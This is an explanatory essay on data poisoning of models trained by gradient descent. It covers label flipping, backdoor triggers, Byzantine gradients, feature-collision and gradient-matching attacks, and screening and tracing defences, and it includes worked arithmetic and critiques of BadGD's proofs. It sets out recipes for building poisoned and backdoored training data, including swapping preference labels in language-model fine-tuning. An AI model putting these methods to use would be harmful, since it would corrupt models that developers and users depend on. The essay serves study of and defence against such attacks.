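# Data-Centric Vulnerabilities of Gradient Descent and How They Are Identified

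## How gradient descent turns training examples into behaviour

Gradient descent is the standard procedure for training neural networks, from small image classifiers to the large language models behind chatbots. It starts with a model that does nothing useful, then repeatedly measures how badly the model fits a collection of examples and changes it slightly to fit them better. No step checks whether an example is true, safe or honestly supplied. A few bad examples, or many that look harmless individually, can therefore teach a model to misbehave, and an attacker can cause this by changing only the training data.

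### One training step

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A training example is one item the model trains on, such as a document, an image with its label, or a prompt with its answer. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model fits an example. It is high when an image classifier gives a low probability to the recorded label, or when a language model gives a low probability to the word that comes next in the text.

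The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. It has one entry per parameter, and training steps the opposite way. The developer chooses a small positive number, the learning rate, that scales the length of the step. Wang and Cheng (2024), in *BadGD*, a theoretical treatment of attacks on gradient descent, write the average loss of a model with parameters w on a dataset D of n examples as

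L(w, D) = (1/n) × [ℓ(w; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(w; xₙ, yₙ)]

where each x is an input, each y is the answer recorded for it, and ℓ is the loss on that one example. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a single training step comes to

w′ = w − (learning rate) × (mean gradient over the examples).

Calculating that mean over millions of examples at every step would take too much compute. Developers instead draw a batch, a small random subset of the data, and use its mean gradient. This variant is called stochastic gradient descent.

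The arithmetic is easy to follow on the smallest possible model, f(x) = wx, which has one parameter. Let the loss be the squared error, (wx − y)². Its gradient is 2x(wx − y). Suppose the dataset holds nine identical examples, each with x = 1 and y = 1, and training starts at w = 0. The model predicts 0 where the data has 1, so each example has a loss of 1 and a gradient of 2 × 1 × (0 − 1) = −2. The mean of nine copies of −2 is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1,

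w′ = 0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.2.

The prediction has moved from 0 to 0.2, and the loss on each example has fallen from 1 to 0.64. At the next step the gradient is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6, which takes w to 0.36. Each further step moves w a fifth of the remaining distance to 1.

If the right answer for x = 1 is really 5, and someone typed 1 nine times by mistake or on purpose, every number above stays the same. The formula doesn't include the right answer, or the identity or motive of whoever supplied the data. A false or malicious example has the same weight in the mean as an honest one, 1/n, though a single example with a very large gradient can dominate the mean. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Witches' Brew*, a study of attacks on image classifiers, that even minor changes in the gradients during gradient descent can affect the finished model.

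### Large models can fit almost anything

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) casts considerable doubt on the idea that false examples are hard to fit. If they were, a developer could find labels that contradict the rest of the dataset by looking for examples whose loss stays high.

In one experiment, researchers took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. This left no pattern linking images to labels, so a network could fit the data only by memorising which label went with each image. A network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.78% on new images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The same network, trained in the same way on the true labels, scored about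 86% on new images. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The researchers kept the settings they had used for true labels, and training took only modestly longer.

Standard precautions against memorisation did little to prevent it. With two of them in use, the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of the random labels. However, AlexNet, an older design, failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when the researchers used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

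In a variation closer to the situation of a developer with some bad data, Zhang and colleagues corrupted a share of the CIFAR-10 labels, increasing it in steps from none to all. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, while their errors on new images rose steadily. At the intermediate levels, they learned the real pattern from the clean labels and memorised the corrupted ones. A low loss on an example at the end of training is therefore no evidence that its label is right.

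This result concerns capacity, so it does not show that every training run absorbs every bad example. The networks in the experiment trained on the same images many times. Large language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, so a single false sentence may have little effect.

Researchers also have no settled account of why networks with this much capacity do well on new data. Classical learning theory guarantees that success on the training data carries over to new data when the class of models is simple enough, but a class that can fit random labels is far too rich for this guarantee to be informative. On newer accounts, training favours the simplest of the many models that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to good predictions, so these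 accounts appeal to simplicity where classical theory had a proof. Without a settled theory of generalisation, it is hard to predict which bad examples the model will only memorise and which will change its answers to new inputs.

### The stages of training

An image classifier may go through a single round of training, but a language model goes through several, each with different examples. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts with answers that the model should imitate.

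In preference training, an example is a prompt with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. The older method first trains a reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preferences with a simple loss. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens this method to supervised learning. Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If someone swaps the two answers in the record, that example pushes the model in the opposite direction.

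Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey of the attacks, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, that each of these stages is a potential entry point for an attacker. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting data into a pretraining set, whereas tampering with preference data requires access to the people or systems that record the preferences.

### Poisoned examples, triggers and backdoors

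A poisoned example is a training example that someone has added or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

Some attackers try to make the whole model worse. NIST calls this an availability attack, because a sufficiently bad model is no longer available for use. In an early attack on spam filters, the attackers filled spam emails with long runs of words common in legitimate mail, and filters trained on those emails began to block legitimate messages. The crudest availability attack is label flipping, in which attackers attach wrong labels to otherwise normal examples.

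Other attackers want one particular error and would like everything else to go on working. In targeted poisoning, the model errs on a few inputs that the attacker has picked in advance. In a backdoor attack, it errs on any input that contains a particular feature, the trigger. A backdoor is the learned behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the first backdoored networks of this kind. The recipe for images is simple. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choosing. The patch is the one thing those images share that goes reliably with the new label, so the steps that lower the loss on them strengthen the link from patch to label. Ordinary images, which lack the patch, do little to weaken it. (Terminology varies here. Wang and Cheng use "backdoor trigger"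 for the added training example itself. In the more common usage, followed from here on, the trigger is the feature in the input.)

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared label flipping with a backdoor on two small image datasets. For the backdoor, they stamped a 3×3-pixel white square in the corner of some training images and relabelled them as class 0. On handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) trained on clean data was 90.05% accurate. Flipping 20% of the labels reduced its accuracy to 83%. With the backdoor in 5% of the training images, the classifier was 90.10% accurate on normal test images but put 98.6% of stamped test images into class 0. The attack succeeded at least 96.7% of the time in every backdoor condition they tested.

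Someone who checks only ordinary accuracy would thus notice the flipped labels but pass the backdoored model. The experiment is small, with simple models and a conspicuous trigger, and 5% is a large share of a dataset for an attacker to control. One of the models most susceptible to the backdoor was a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained without gradient descent, so the weakness seems to come from fitting examples in general. Gradient descent matters because the largest models are trained with it, and because both attackers and investigators can use its gradients in their calculations.

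A human checker can also find wrong labels. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by keeping the correct label on every altered example. The attacker changes only the input, often too slightly for a person to notice. NIST gives malware detection as a realistic case, where anyone can submit a file to a shared database and antivirus software then assigns the label, so the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than ordinary backdoors.

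NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training, and it documents only a handful of real-world cases. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016, less than 24 hours after release, because users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. People also submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which then misclassified the family. In each case, the operator kept updating the system on material that outsiders sent in. The short list of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, because a successful backdoor barely changes a model's ordinary accuracy and can go unnoticed.

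### Screening and tracing

Training data can cause harm without an attacker. Developers can fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples and find that it behaves badly far outside that set, which researchers call emergent misalignment. With or without an attacker, the questions are how the examples produce the harm and how to find the ones responsible.

Screening means searching a dataset for suspicious examples, usually before training and without knowing what harm they might do. It can prevent the harm, but it relies on bad examples looking different from good ones. NIST reports that screening for backdoors works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks.

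Tracing starts from a behaviour that someone has already observed and works back to the training examples that caused it. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) proposed tracing as a complement to defences, arguing that attackers routinely break new defences soon after publication. Their method starts with an input that the deployed model got wrong, then repeatedly clusters and prunes the training set to narrow it down to the examples behind the error. In their tests, over 98.4% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found 96.8% of all the poisoned examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that the method does less well when the training data is unbalanced.

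Unlike screening, tracing can begin only after somebody notices the behaviour, which for a backdoor may mean waiting until the attacker uses it. The investigator also needs the training data. But tracing can find the responsible examples even when they look normal, and it works equally well when nobody intended harm.

It also raises the harder problem of defining when an example is responsible for a behaviour. In the most natural sense, an example is responsible if the behaviour would have been weaker or absent without it. This is hard to calculate from the update rule. The final parameters are the starting parameters minus all the steps, and every step is an average over examples, but each gradient depends on where the earlier steps have left the model. In the one-parameter case above, the same nine examples contributed −2 at the first step and −1.6 at the second, only because the first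 step had already changed the parameter. Removing one example therefore changes every later gradient, including those of the examples that remain. The direct way to measure an example's contribution is to train again without it, which would take a million training runs for a million examples. Data attribution, the general name for estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, consists largely of ways to avoid this retraining.

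## How far one added example can move the model

An example's effect on the finished model is hard to work out, but calculating its effect on a single step, at fixed parameters, takes only a line or two of algebra. Wang and Cheng base BadGD on this calculation.

Suppose a dataset has n clean examples, and their mean gradient at the current parameters is g. Someone adds one more example, v, with gradient g_v. The clean gradients sum to n × g, so the mean over all n + 1 examples is (n × g + g_v) / (n + 1). Subtracting the old mean, g, leaves

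change in mean gradient = (1/(n + 1)) × (g_v − g).

The derivation uses only the definition of a mean, so the loss obeys the same rule. If the clean examples have mean loss L and v has loss ℓ_v, then

change in mean loss = (1/(n + 1)) × (ℓ_v − L).

Both identities are exact and hold for any model and any loss. An added example shifts the step by the distance between its gradient and the clean mean, divided by n + 1, so an example whose gradient equals the clean mean changes nothing in that step, even if the example is false. Making the dataset ten times as large cuts the shift to about a tenth, but this protects the model only if something limits how large g_v can be.

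### The identity in numbers

Once training has brought w to 1 in the earlier one-parameter model f(x) = wx, the loss and gradient on its nine examples with x = 1 and y = 1 are both zero, so further training on these examples would not change w.

Now add one example with x = −9 and y = 1. The model predicts −9, so the loss on this example is (−9 − 1)² = 100 and its gradient is 2 × (−9) × (−9 − 1) = 180. By the identities, the mean loss rises by 100/10 = 10 and the mean gradient by 180/10 = 18. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next step gives

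w′ = 1 − 0.1 × 18 = −0.8.

The model now predicts −0.8 for the nine of its ten training examples whose target is 1, and the loss on each of those nine has risen from 0 to 3.24. The step still lowered the mean loss over all ten examples, the only measure training uses, from 10 to 6.76.

After the first step, w is −0.8 and the added example's gradient has changed sign. The next step takes w back up to 0.64. The swings continue, each 20% smaller than the last, and w settles at 0, the value that fits all ten examples best. The model is left predicting 0 for everything, which is bad, but less bad than its state after the first step.

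With x = −10 instead of −9, the first step is similar, with a mean gradient of 22 rather than 18. But each swing is about 18% larger than the one before, so training never settles. This difference is hard to predict from a calculation for one step.

Training in batches concentrates an added example's direct effect into one step per pass through the data. Suppose the same added example, with its gradient of 180, is one of a million examples. If every step used the full dataset, it would shift each mean gradient by only 0.00018. With batches of 100, it shifts the mean gradient by 1.8 in one step out of 10,000 and is absent from the rest. Over those 10,000 steps, the total push is about the same either way, ignoring how the gradient changes as the model moves.

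### BadGD's three constructions

Wang and Cheng consider an attacker who adds the single example that disturbs training most, and measure the disturbance in three ways. Their "Max RiskWarp Trigger" is the example that raises the mean loss most. The "Max GradWarp Trigger" changes the mean gradient most, and the "Max GradDistWarp Trigger" does the same for gradient descent with random noise. "Trigger" here means the added example, and none of the three plants a backdoor.

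In these identities, the factor 1/(n + 1) is the same for every candidate, so the attacker only has to find the example with the highest loss, or the one whose gradient lies furthest from the clean mean. For linear regression with squared error, Wang and Cheng give explicit solutions. To raise the loss, they choose an input that points opposite to the model's weights, scale it by a factor α, and set the recorded answer to the largest permitted value, B. The example above, x = −9 and y = 1, follows this method with w = 1, α = 9 and B = 1.

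The noisy version comes from research on privacy. Developers who train on personal records sometimes add random noise to each gradient so that nobody can tell from the updates whether a given person's record was in the data. Differential privacy formally guarantees that adding or changing one record alters the probability of any outcome only slightly. Privacy auditing tests such a guarantee by inserting a chosen example, often called a canary, and measuring how reliably an observer of the updates can tell that it was there. If the observer does better than the guarantee allows, the guarantee is false.

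An auditor, like BadGD's attacker, therefore wants an example that moves the gradient as far as possible. Wang and Cheng consider earlier choices of canary largely ad hoc and offer their constructions as a systematic replacement.

Detection depends on d, the shift in the mean gradient divided by the standard deviation of the noise. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes d = 0.5 as reasonably private and d = 3 as basically not private, since at d = 3 an observer can keep the rates of false alarms and misses at about 7% each.

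In the numerical case the shift is 18, so reducing d to 0.5 would take noise with a standard deviation of 36. The clean mean gradient at w = 0 is only −2, so noise that large would obscure it. Noise alone can't hide an example of unlimited size, so private training normally also clips each example's gradient to a maximum length. Wang and Cheng's version adds noise without clipping.

### Problems in the analysis

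The identities are correct, but several of the results that Wang and Cheng derive from them are weaker than their names suggest.

Wang and Cheng's recipe for "maximum" loss does give the highest possible loss if the input's length is limited, but they limit only the recorded answer, to B. They leave the stretching factor α free, and the distortion grows with α², so a longer example always does more damage and no maximum exists. They acknowledge in their proof that the term can be infinite without a limit on the input's length.

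The gradient construction has a more serious fault, because limiting the length doesn't fix it. In the numerical case with α = 9, it gives the example x = 9, y = 1/9, whose gradient is 2 × 9 × (9 − 1/9) = 160. The example built to raise the loss has an input of the same size but a larger gradient, 180. The mistake seems to be in the choice of y. The proof completes a square in y and picks the value that makes the squared term zero, which minimises that part of the expression instead of maximising it. Wang and Cheng notice that the result doesn't match their design principle and suggest that the way they measure length may be the cause.

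Their formula for the noisy case (Lemma 4) also appears to be the wrong way round. Imagine an observer who sees an update and must decide whether v was in the data. Let a be the rate of false alarms the observer will accept. Wang and Cheng take from Dong and colleagues the trade-off function, defined as the lowest achievable rate of misses at that a. For two normal distributions a distance d apart, measured in standard deviations, Dong and colleagues prove that it equals

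Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − d),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Lemma 4 has 1 minus this expression. That is the test's power, the probability that the observer detects v.

When d = 0, the added example changes nothing, so the observer can only guess. An observer who guesses "present" 5% of the time will miss the example 95% of the time. The formula of Dong and colleagues gives this miss rate, 0.95, but Lemma 4 gives 0.05.

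This slip does little harm because a second one offsets it. Wang and Cheng define their third construction as the example that maximises the trade-off function. Taken literally, that is the example an observer is most likely to miss, which is the opposite of what they want. If the function is really the power, maximising it gives the most detectable example, as intended. Either way, the attacker or auditor should make d as large as possible.

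The last result is a lower limit on the privacy budget ε, which measures how much a differentially private procedure may reveal (smaller is more private). The limit is 0.69 + ln(δ − Φ(μ/2)), where μ is the ratio of shift to noise and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. Since μ is never negative, Φ(μ/2) is at least 0.5, so the logarithm is defined only if δ is above 0.5. Developers set δ close to zero, so the formula gives no limit for any realistic guarantee.

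Wang and Cheng analyse a single step at fixed weights, use linear regression as their worked case, and report no experiments. BadGD is therefore useful for its exact account of one step and its precise statement of what an attacker or auditor might maximise, but it provides no evidence about how far one example can move a trained neural network.

### One arbitrary gradient defeats any average

Researchers studying distributed training knew about the weakness of averages before BadGD. In distributed training, many machines each calculate a gradient on their share of the data, and a central server averages the results. A Byzantine machine is one that may send anything, through a fault or through malice. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one such machine is enough to control the average completely.

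The proof amounts to solving an equation for one unknown. Suppose nine honest machines each send a gradient of −2, as the nine clean examples do at w = 0, and an attacker who controls the tenth wants the mean to be +2, so that the model moves in exactly the wrong direction. The ten gradients must sum to 20 and the honest ones sum to −18, so the tenth machine sends 38. The attacker could obtain any other mean the same way. Fixed weights don't prevent this, because the equation has a solution for any weighted sum that gives the bad machine a nonzero weight.

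The proof assumes that the bad machine has access to the other gradients before it sends its own. Without that access, it couldn't move the average to an exact target, but it could still ruin the average by sending a very large gradient.

The server can do better with a rule that isn't a weighted sum. Blanchard and colleagues propose Krum, which selects the gradient that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. With n machines of which f are bad, their guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so the honest machines must be in the majority. The honest gradients must also be fairly close to one another, which is harder to ensure for larger models.

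### When the attacker can supply only data

Someone who posts a web page or uploads a labelled image supplies only an example, and the developer calculates the gradient from it. How much influence this gives them, compared with someone who could send any gradient, depends on which gradients real examples can produce.

In linear regression with unrestricted data, one wrong number in a spreadsheet can move the model as far as the malicious machine can. An example with x = 1 has gradient 2 × (w − y), so at w = 0, the label y = −19 produces the required gradient of 38.

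Classifiers are harder to push with labels alone. They usually train with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. As El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, derive for a linear classifier, an example's gradient for each class is

(p − T) × x,

where p is the probability the model gives to that class, and T is 1 if the class is the recorded label and 0 otherwise. The factor p − T always lies between −1 and 1. For a fixed input, then, even the worst possible label produces a gradient of limited length. Squared error has no such limit, because a label can be wrong by any amount.

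Flipping many labels can still harm the model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi let an attacker see the full model in every round of training and choose again which labels to flip. Flipping 5% of the labels was enough to reduce accuracy substantially or make training unstable, and well-chosen flips did more damage than the same number of random ones. For a given number of flips, the attacker could also do more damage by choosing from a larger pool of examples than by flipping a larger share of a small pool.

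If the attacker also controls the input, they can choose the x in the formula, and a single example can again be enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one added example can implant a working backdoor in linear models and in a standard type of neural network. Earlier proofs for a single example assumed that the attacker knew all the training data or its exact distribution. Here the attacker needs to know only general facts, such as the number of training examples, the maximum length of an input and some settings of the training procedure.

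For a linear classifier, the added input must be long, and the length that the proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean examples, as expected from the factor 1/(n + 1). It also depends on how closely the clean data line up with the direction the attacker chose. With 1,000 clean inputs of length at most 1, and a cosine similarity to that direction of at most 0.1, the proof requires an added input more than 100 times as long as any clean input.

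In experiments on standard datasets, Peinemann and colleagues found that far shorter examples succeeded every time. They did not study whether a developer would notice such an example, and a simple check on the length of inputs might well catch the longer ones. In many settings the data format also limits the length. For example, a pixel in an ordinary image can't exceed 255.

For models with a convex loss, meaning a loss surface without separate valleys where training can get stuck, a more general result connects data poisoning and false-gradient attacks. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) studies a system in which each user trains a personal model on their own data and all the personal models pull on a shared one. It proves that if a malicious user could steer the shared model to some target by sending false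 gradients that converge over time, the same user can get it as close to that target as they like by supplying false data and otherwise following the rules. The user supplies enough data consistent with a suitable personal model for the system to learn that model, which then pulls on the shared one just as the false gradients would have. However, the match takes a whole dataset and concerns where training ends up, so it doesn't let one example reproduce an arbitrary gradient at a given step.

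Neural networks are non-convex, and a count of dimensions suggests that poisoned data should be a much weaker attack on them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while even a small network has over a million parameters. Changing the image can therefore produce gradients in only a small fraction of the possible directions, and the gradient an attacker wants may not be among them.

Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how much this matters using three known attacks that rely on false gradients. One reverses the mean gradient so that training raises the loss, and another turns it at right angles to the honest direction so that training stalls. The third, Little is Enough, shifts it by an amount that resembles the normal variation among honest gradients. For each attack, they searched for valid images whose gradients came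 as close as possible to the false ones, and added those images to the training batches instead of sending the false gradients. To make the comparison fair, they let both kinds of attacker see the model's weights at every step, use a separate collection of similar images, and add new material to every batch.

With ordinary averaging, attackers who could send gradients for 1% of each batch reduced the network to about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, using any of the three attacks. Attackers who could send only images had mixed success. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, Little is Enough at 1% made training diverge in three of four runs, while the other two attacks at most slowed it slightly.

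Images never made the same network collapse under Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that normalises its step size. The ranges below cover the three attacks.

| Attacker's share of each batch | Best accuracy when the attacker sends gradients | Best accuracy when the attacker sends images | Passes through the data to reach it, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 9.9–10.2% | 66.3–66.4% | 5–6 |
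| 5% | 9.8–10.3% | 65.3–66.5% | 7 |
| 10% | 10.0–10.1% | 63.6–65.7% | 10–19 |
| 20% | 10.0–10.2% | 61.2–62.5% | 17–34 |

The images still did damage here, mostly by making training take longer. Adam is not a reliable defence either, because a different kind of network, a small vision transformer, collapsed when trained with it once the attacker's share was high enough.

Bouaziz and colleagues also varied which images the attacker could use. The attack was strongest when pixel values could be any number, weaker when they had to form a valid image, and weakest when the image had to be close to a real one. Replacing the average with a version of Krum set to tolerate 10% bad gradients made training more robust overall. But when images made to imitate the Little is Enough attack were 5% of the batch, they got past the filter about nine times in ten and sharply reduced accuracy.

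In these experiments, data alone could sometimes ruin a neural network, but much less reliably than false gradients could. The attacker also had far more access than someone who contributes to a dataset once and never sees the model, and Bouaziz and colleagues call their own assumptions impractical for now. Earlier attacks that used data prepared in advance either reduced a neural network's overall accuracy only slightly or needed at least 80% of the training data, although causing one chosen error takes much less.

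## Examples built to push the model toward a chosen error

Suppose a company trains a system to classify images of luggage, and an attacker wants it to classify one particular bag as safe. The crude method is to add a picture of that bag to the training data with the label "safe", but anyone checking the labels could spot it. A clean-label attacker instead makes small changes to pictures of bags that are safe. Those changes have to cause the trained model to misclassify the attacker's bag, even though that bag isn't in the training data.

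### A problem inside a problem

The attacker chooses the data, the victim trains on it, and the attacker cares only about the trained result. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best reply. The attacker's task has two levels:

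choose changes Δ that minimise ℓ(w(Δ); target image, wrong label),

where w(Δ) are the parameters that minimise the training loss on the changed data.

The outer loss, called the adversarial loss, is low when the trained model gives the target the label the attacker wants. The attacker may change only a small share of the images, and each pixel only slightly.

In the one-parameter model f(x) = wx, this problem has an exact solution. Suppose the attacker adds one example with input x and y = 1 to the nine examples with x = 1 and y = 1. Setting the mean gradient to zero shows that training settles at w = (9 + x)/(9 + x²). For x = −9 this gives 0, as before. An attacker who wants w = 0.5 can solve for x and get about 4.16.

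Deep networks have no such formula. The attacker could try to improve the data by gradient descent, but would need to know how every trained parameter responds to every pixel. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) explains that the classical way to calculate this is impractical because it inverts a matrix describing the curvature of the loss, with one row and one column per parameter. For a small network with a million parameters, that matrix has a trillion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. The calculation also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, which takes too much computation to ensure for a deep network.

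The alternative is to differentiate through the whole training run, which requires storing or reconstructing every intermediate state of the model. MetaPoison, an attack from 2020, differentiated through only a couple of training steps to reduce computation. Geiping and colleagues estimated that it still required as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes of ordinary training.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) removed part of this obstacle. Its method saves a few training states and replays training from them, which gives exact gradients through thousands of steps for models with billions of parameters. With standard training procedures, these gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for improving the data. The researchers therefore adjusted the training procedure so that the result varied more smoothly with the data. Their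 attack then reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, compared with 91% for the best earlier attack. It aimed at overall accuracy rather than one target. Following exact gradients improves the data only a little at a time, so it doesn't guarantee the best possible attack.

### Feature collision

Attackers can avoid the two-level problem if most of the network stays fixed. The earlier layers of an image classifier turn an image into a list of activations, the numbers a model computes internally. The last layer is a linear classifier that draws a boundary between classes in the space of these activations. Developers with little data often take the earlier layers from an existing model and train only the last one.

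Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked this arrangement with feature collision. To make the model label a particular fish as a dog, the attacker starts from a dog picture b and searches for an image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where t is the fish picture and f gives the activations just before the last layer. The first term pulls the activations towards those of the fish, and the second keeps the image looking like the dog. A person labels the result "dog", correctly. To fit that label, the last layer has to move its boundary around a point that almost coincides with the fish, and the fish ends up on the dog side too.

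Shafahi and colleagues froze the earlier layers of a network and attacked 1,099 targets, each time adding one altered image to 1,800 clean ones. Every attack succeeded, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average. The last layer had more weights than there were training examples, so it could fit all of them, and the researchers warn that such a success rate is not generally possible. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also froze the earlier layers but used ten classes and a different network. Feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of the targets they had picked out as easy and 1.2% of the hard ones.

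Shafahi and colleagues altered an image of a frog so that its activations were close to those of a target image of an aeroplane. The attack depended on this similarity, and with this single image it failed when they let every layer train. The early layers changed so that the frog's activations moved back among those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's stayed among those of other aeroplanes and the decision boundary hardly moved. Using fifty altered images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, raised the success rate to about 60% on one pair of classes.

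The attacker also needs to know the victim's model fairly well. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the model, but less reliable when feature extractors differ. Two images that collide in one network may be far apart in another.

### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues dropped the requirement for fixed features by working with the gradients of all the layers. Let a be the gradient of the adversarial loss, which is the gradient the target image would produce if it were in the training set with the wrong label. The attacker can't add that image, but can alter permitted images until their combined gradient, p, points the same way as a. Gradient lengths vary greatly during training, so the attack matches only the direction. It minimises

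B = 1 − (a · p)/(‖a‖ ‖p‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With two parameters and a = (3, 4), altered images with p = (6, 8) give a cosine of 1, so B = 0, a perfect match. If p = (4, −3), the gradients are at right angles, so the cosine is 0 and B = 1.

The calculation uses only the images to be altered and one trained model, whose parameters stay fixed, so it takes far less computation than simulating later training steps. Geiping and colleagues needed less than four GPU hours to prepare poisoned images for ImageNet, and estimated that MetaPoison would take over 500 GPU days.

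Matching gradient directions can teach the model the error because a step that lowers the training loss can then also lower the adversarial loss. Let a be the gradient of the adversarial loss and g the gradient of the full training loss, over clean and altered images together. A small training step of −αg changes the adversarial loss by about −α(a · g), which is negative when the angle between a and g is less than 90 degrees.

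The adversarial descent proposition in *Witches' Brew* adds a limit on the step size, since a step that is too long can overshoot. It assumes that the victim uses gradient descent, that the adversarial loss can't fall forever, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. The adversarial loss then falls at every step for which

αL < β × cos(a, g) × ‖a‖/‖g‖,

where β is a fixed number below 1. (The published statement has the ratio of lengths upside down, but the proof gives this version.) If the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number from some point in training onwards, the adversarial gradient shrinks to zero.

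The proposition doesn't guarantee a successful attack. A zero gradient means only that the adversarial loss has levelled off, possibly at a value too high for the model to make the error. A larger problem is that the proposition assumes the full training gradient aligns with a throughout training, whereas the attacker aligns only the gradient from the altered images, at one setting of the parameters.

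Geiping and colleagues checked how well the adversarial gradient aligned with the gradients of the training batches during real training runs. In a network trained on poisoned data, the average cosine between them stayed positive throughout. In a network trained on clean data, it turned negative after the first phase, so ordinary training pushed the network away from the chosen error.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

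In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the training set, or 500 images, for each of ten random targets. They then trained eight new networks from scratch on each poisoned dataset. They counted a success only if a network gave the target the wrong label the attacker had chosen. The attacker knew the type of network but not its random starting parameters or the order of the data.

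The table compares gradient matching with MetaPoison, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, a variant of feature collision that surrounds the target with several altered images.

| Attack | Success on a 6-layer network | Success on an 18-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

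Both collision attacks worked on the shallow network but almost never on the deeper one. Gradient matching worked on both networks, and average accuracy on other images changed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The success rate depends heavily on the conditions. On a separate benchmark that halved the permitted pixel change to 8 on the 0–255 scale, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time when the victim used the same type of network as the attacker, but only 8% of the time on another type. Preparing the images against a mixture of six models raised the lowest rate to 35%. Attacking several targets at once was also harder. With 4% of the data and 16 targets, the average success rate per target was 18%.

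ImageNet was the more important test at the time, because earlier attacks on networks trained from scratch had required too much computation for a dataset of that size. Altering 0.1% of the images, about 1,300, by changing each pixel value by at most 8 compromised standard networks. With half that budget, the attack still succeeded 80% of the time on an 18-layer network, though the researchers trained only one victim network per target. They also uploaded a poisoned dataset, with larger pixel changes, to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model they couldn't see. In five training runs for a single target, the intended wrong label was always among the model's top five predictions but ranked first only once.

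These attacks are still standard test cases. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for cleaning poisoned data, uses feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as its representative clean-label attacks.

### Why some targets are harder than others

Success rates vary widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. Xu and colleagues applied gradient matching to 100 CIFAR-10 test images of aeroplanes, trying to make the model misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94% over eight training runs per attack. But 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in every run, while 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

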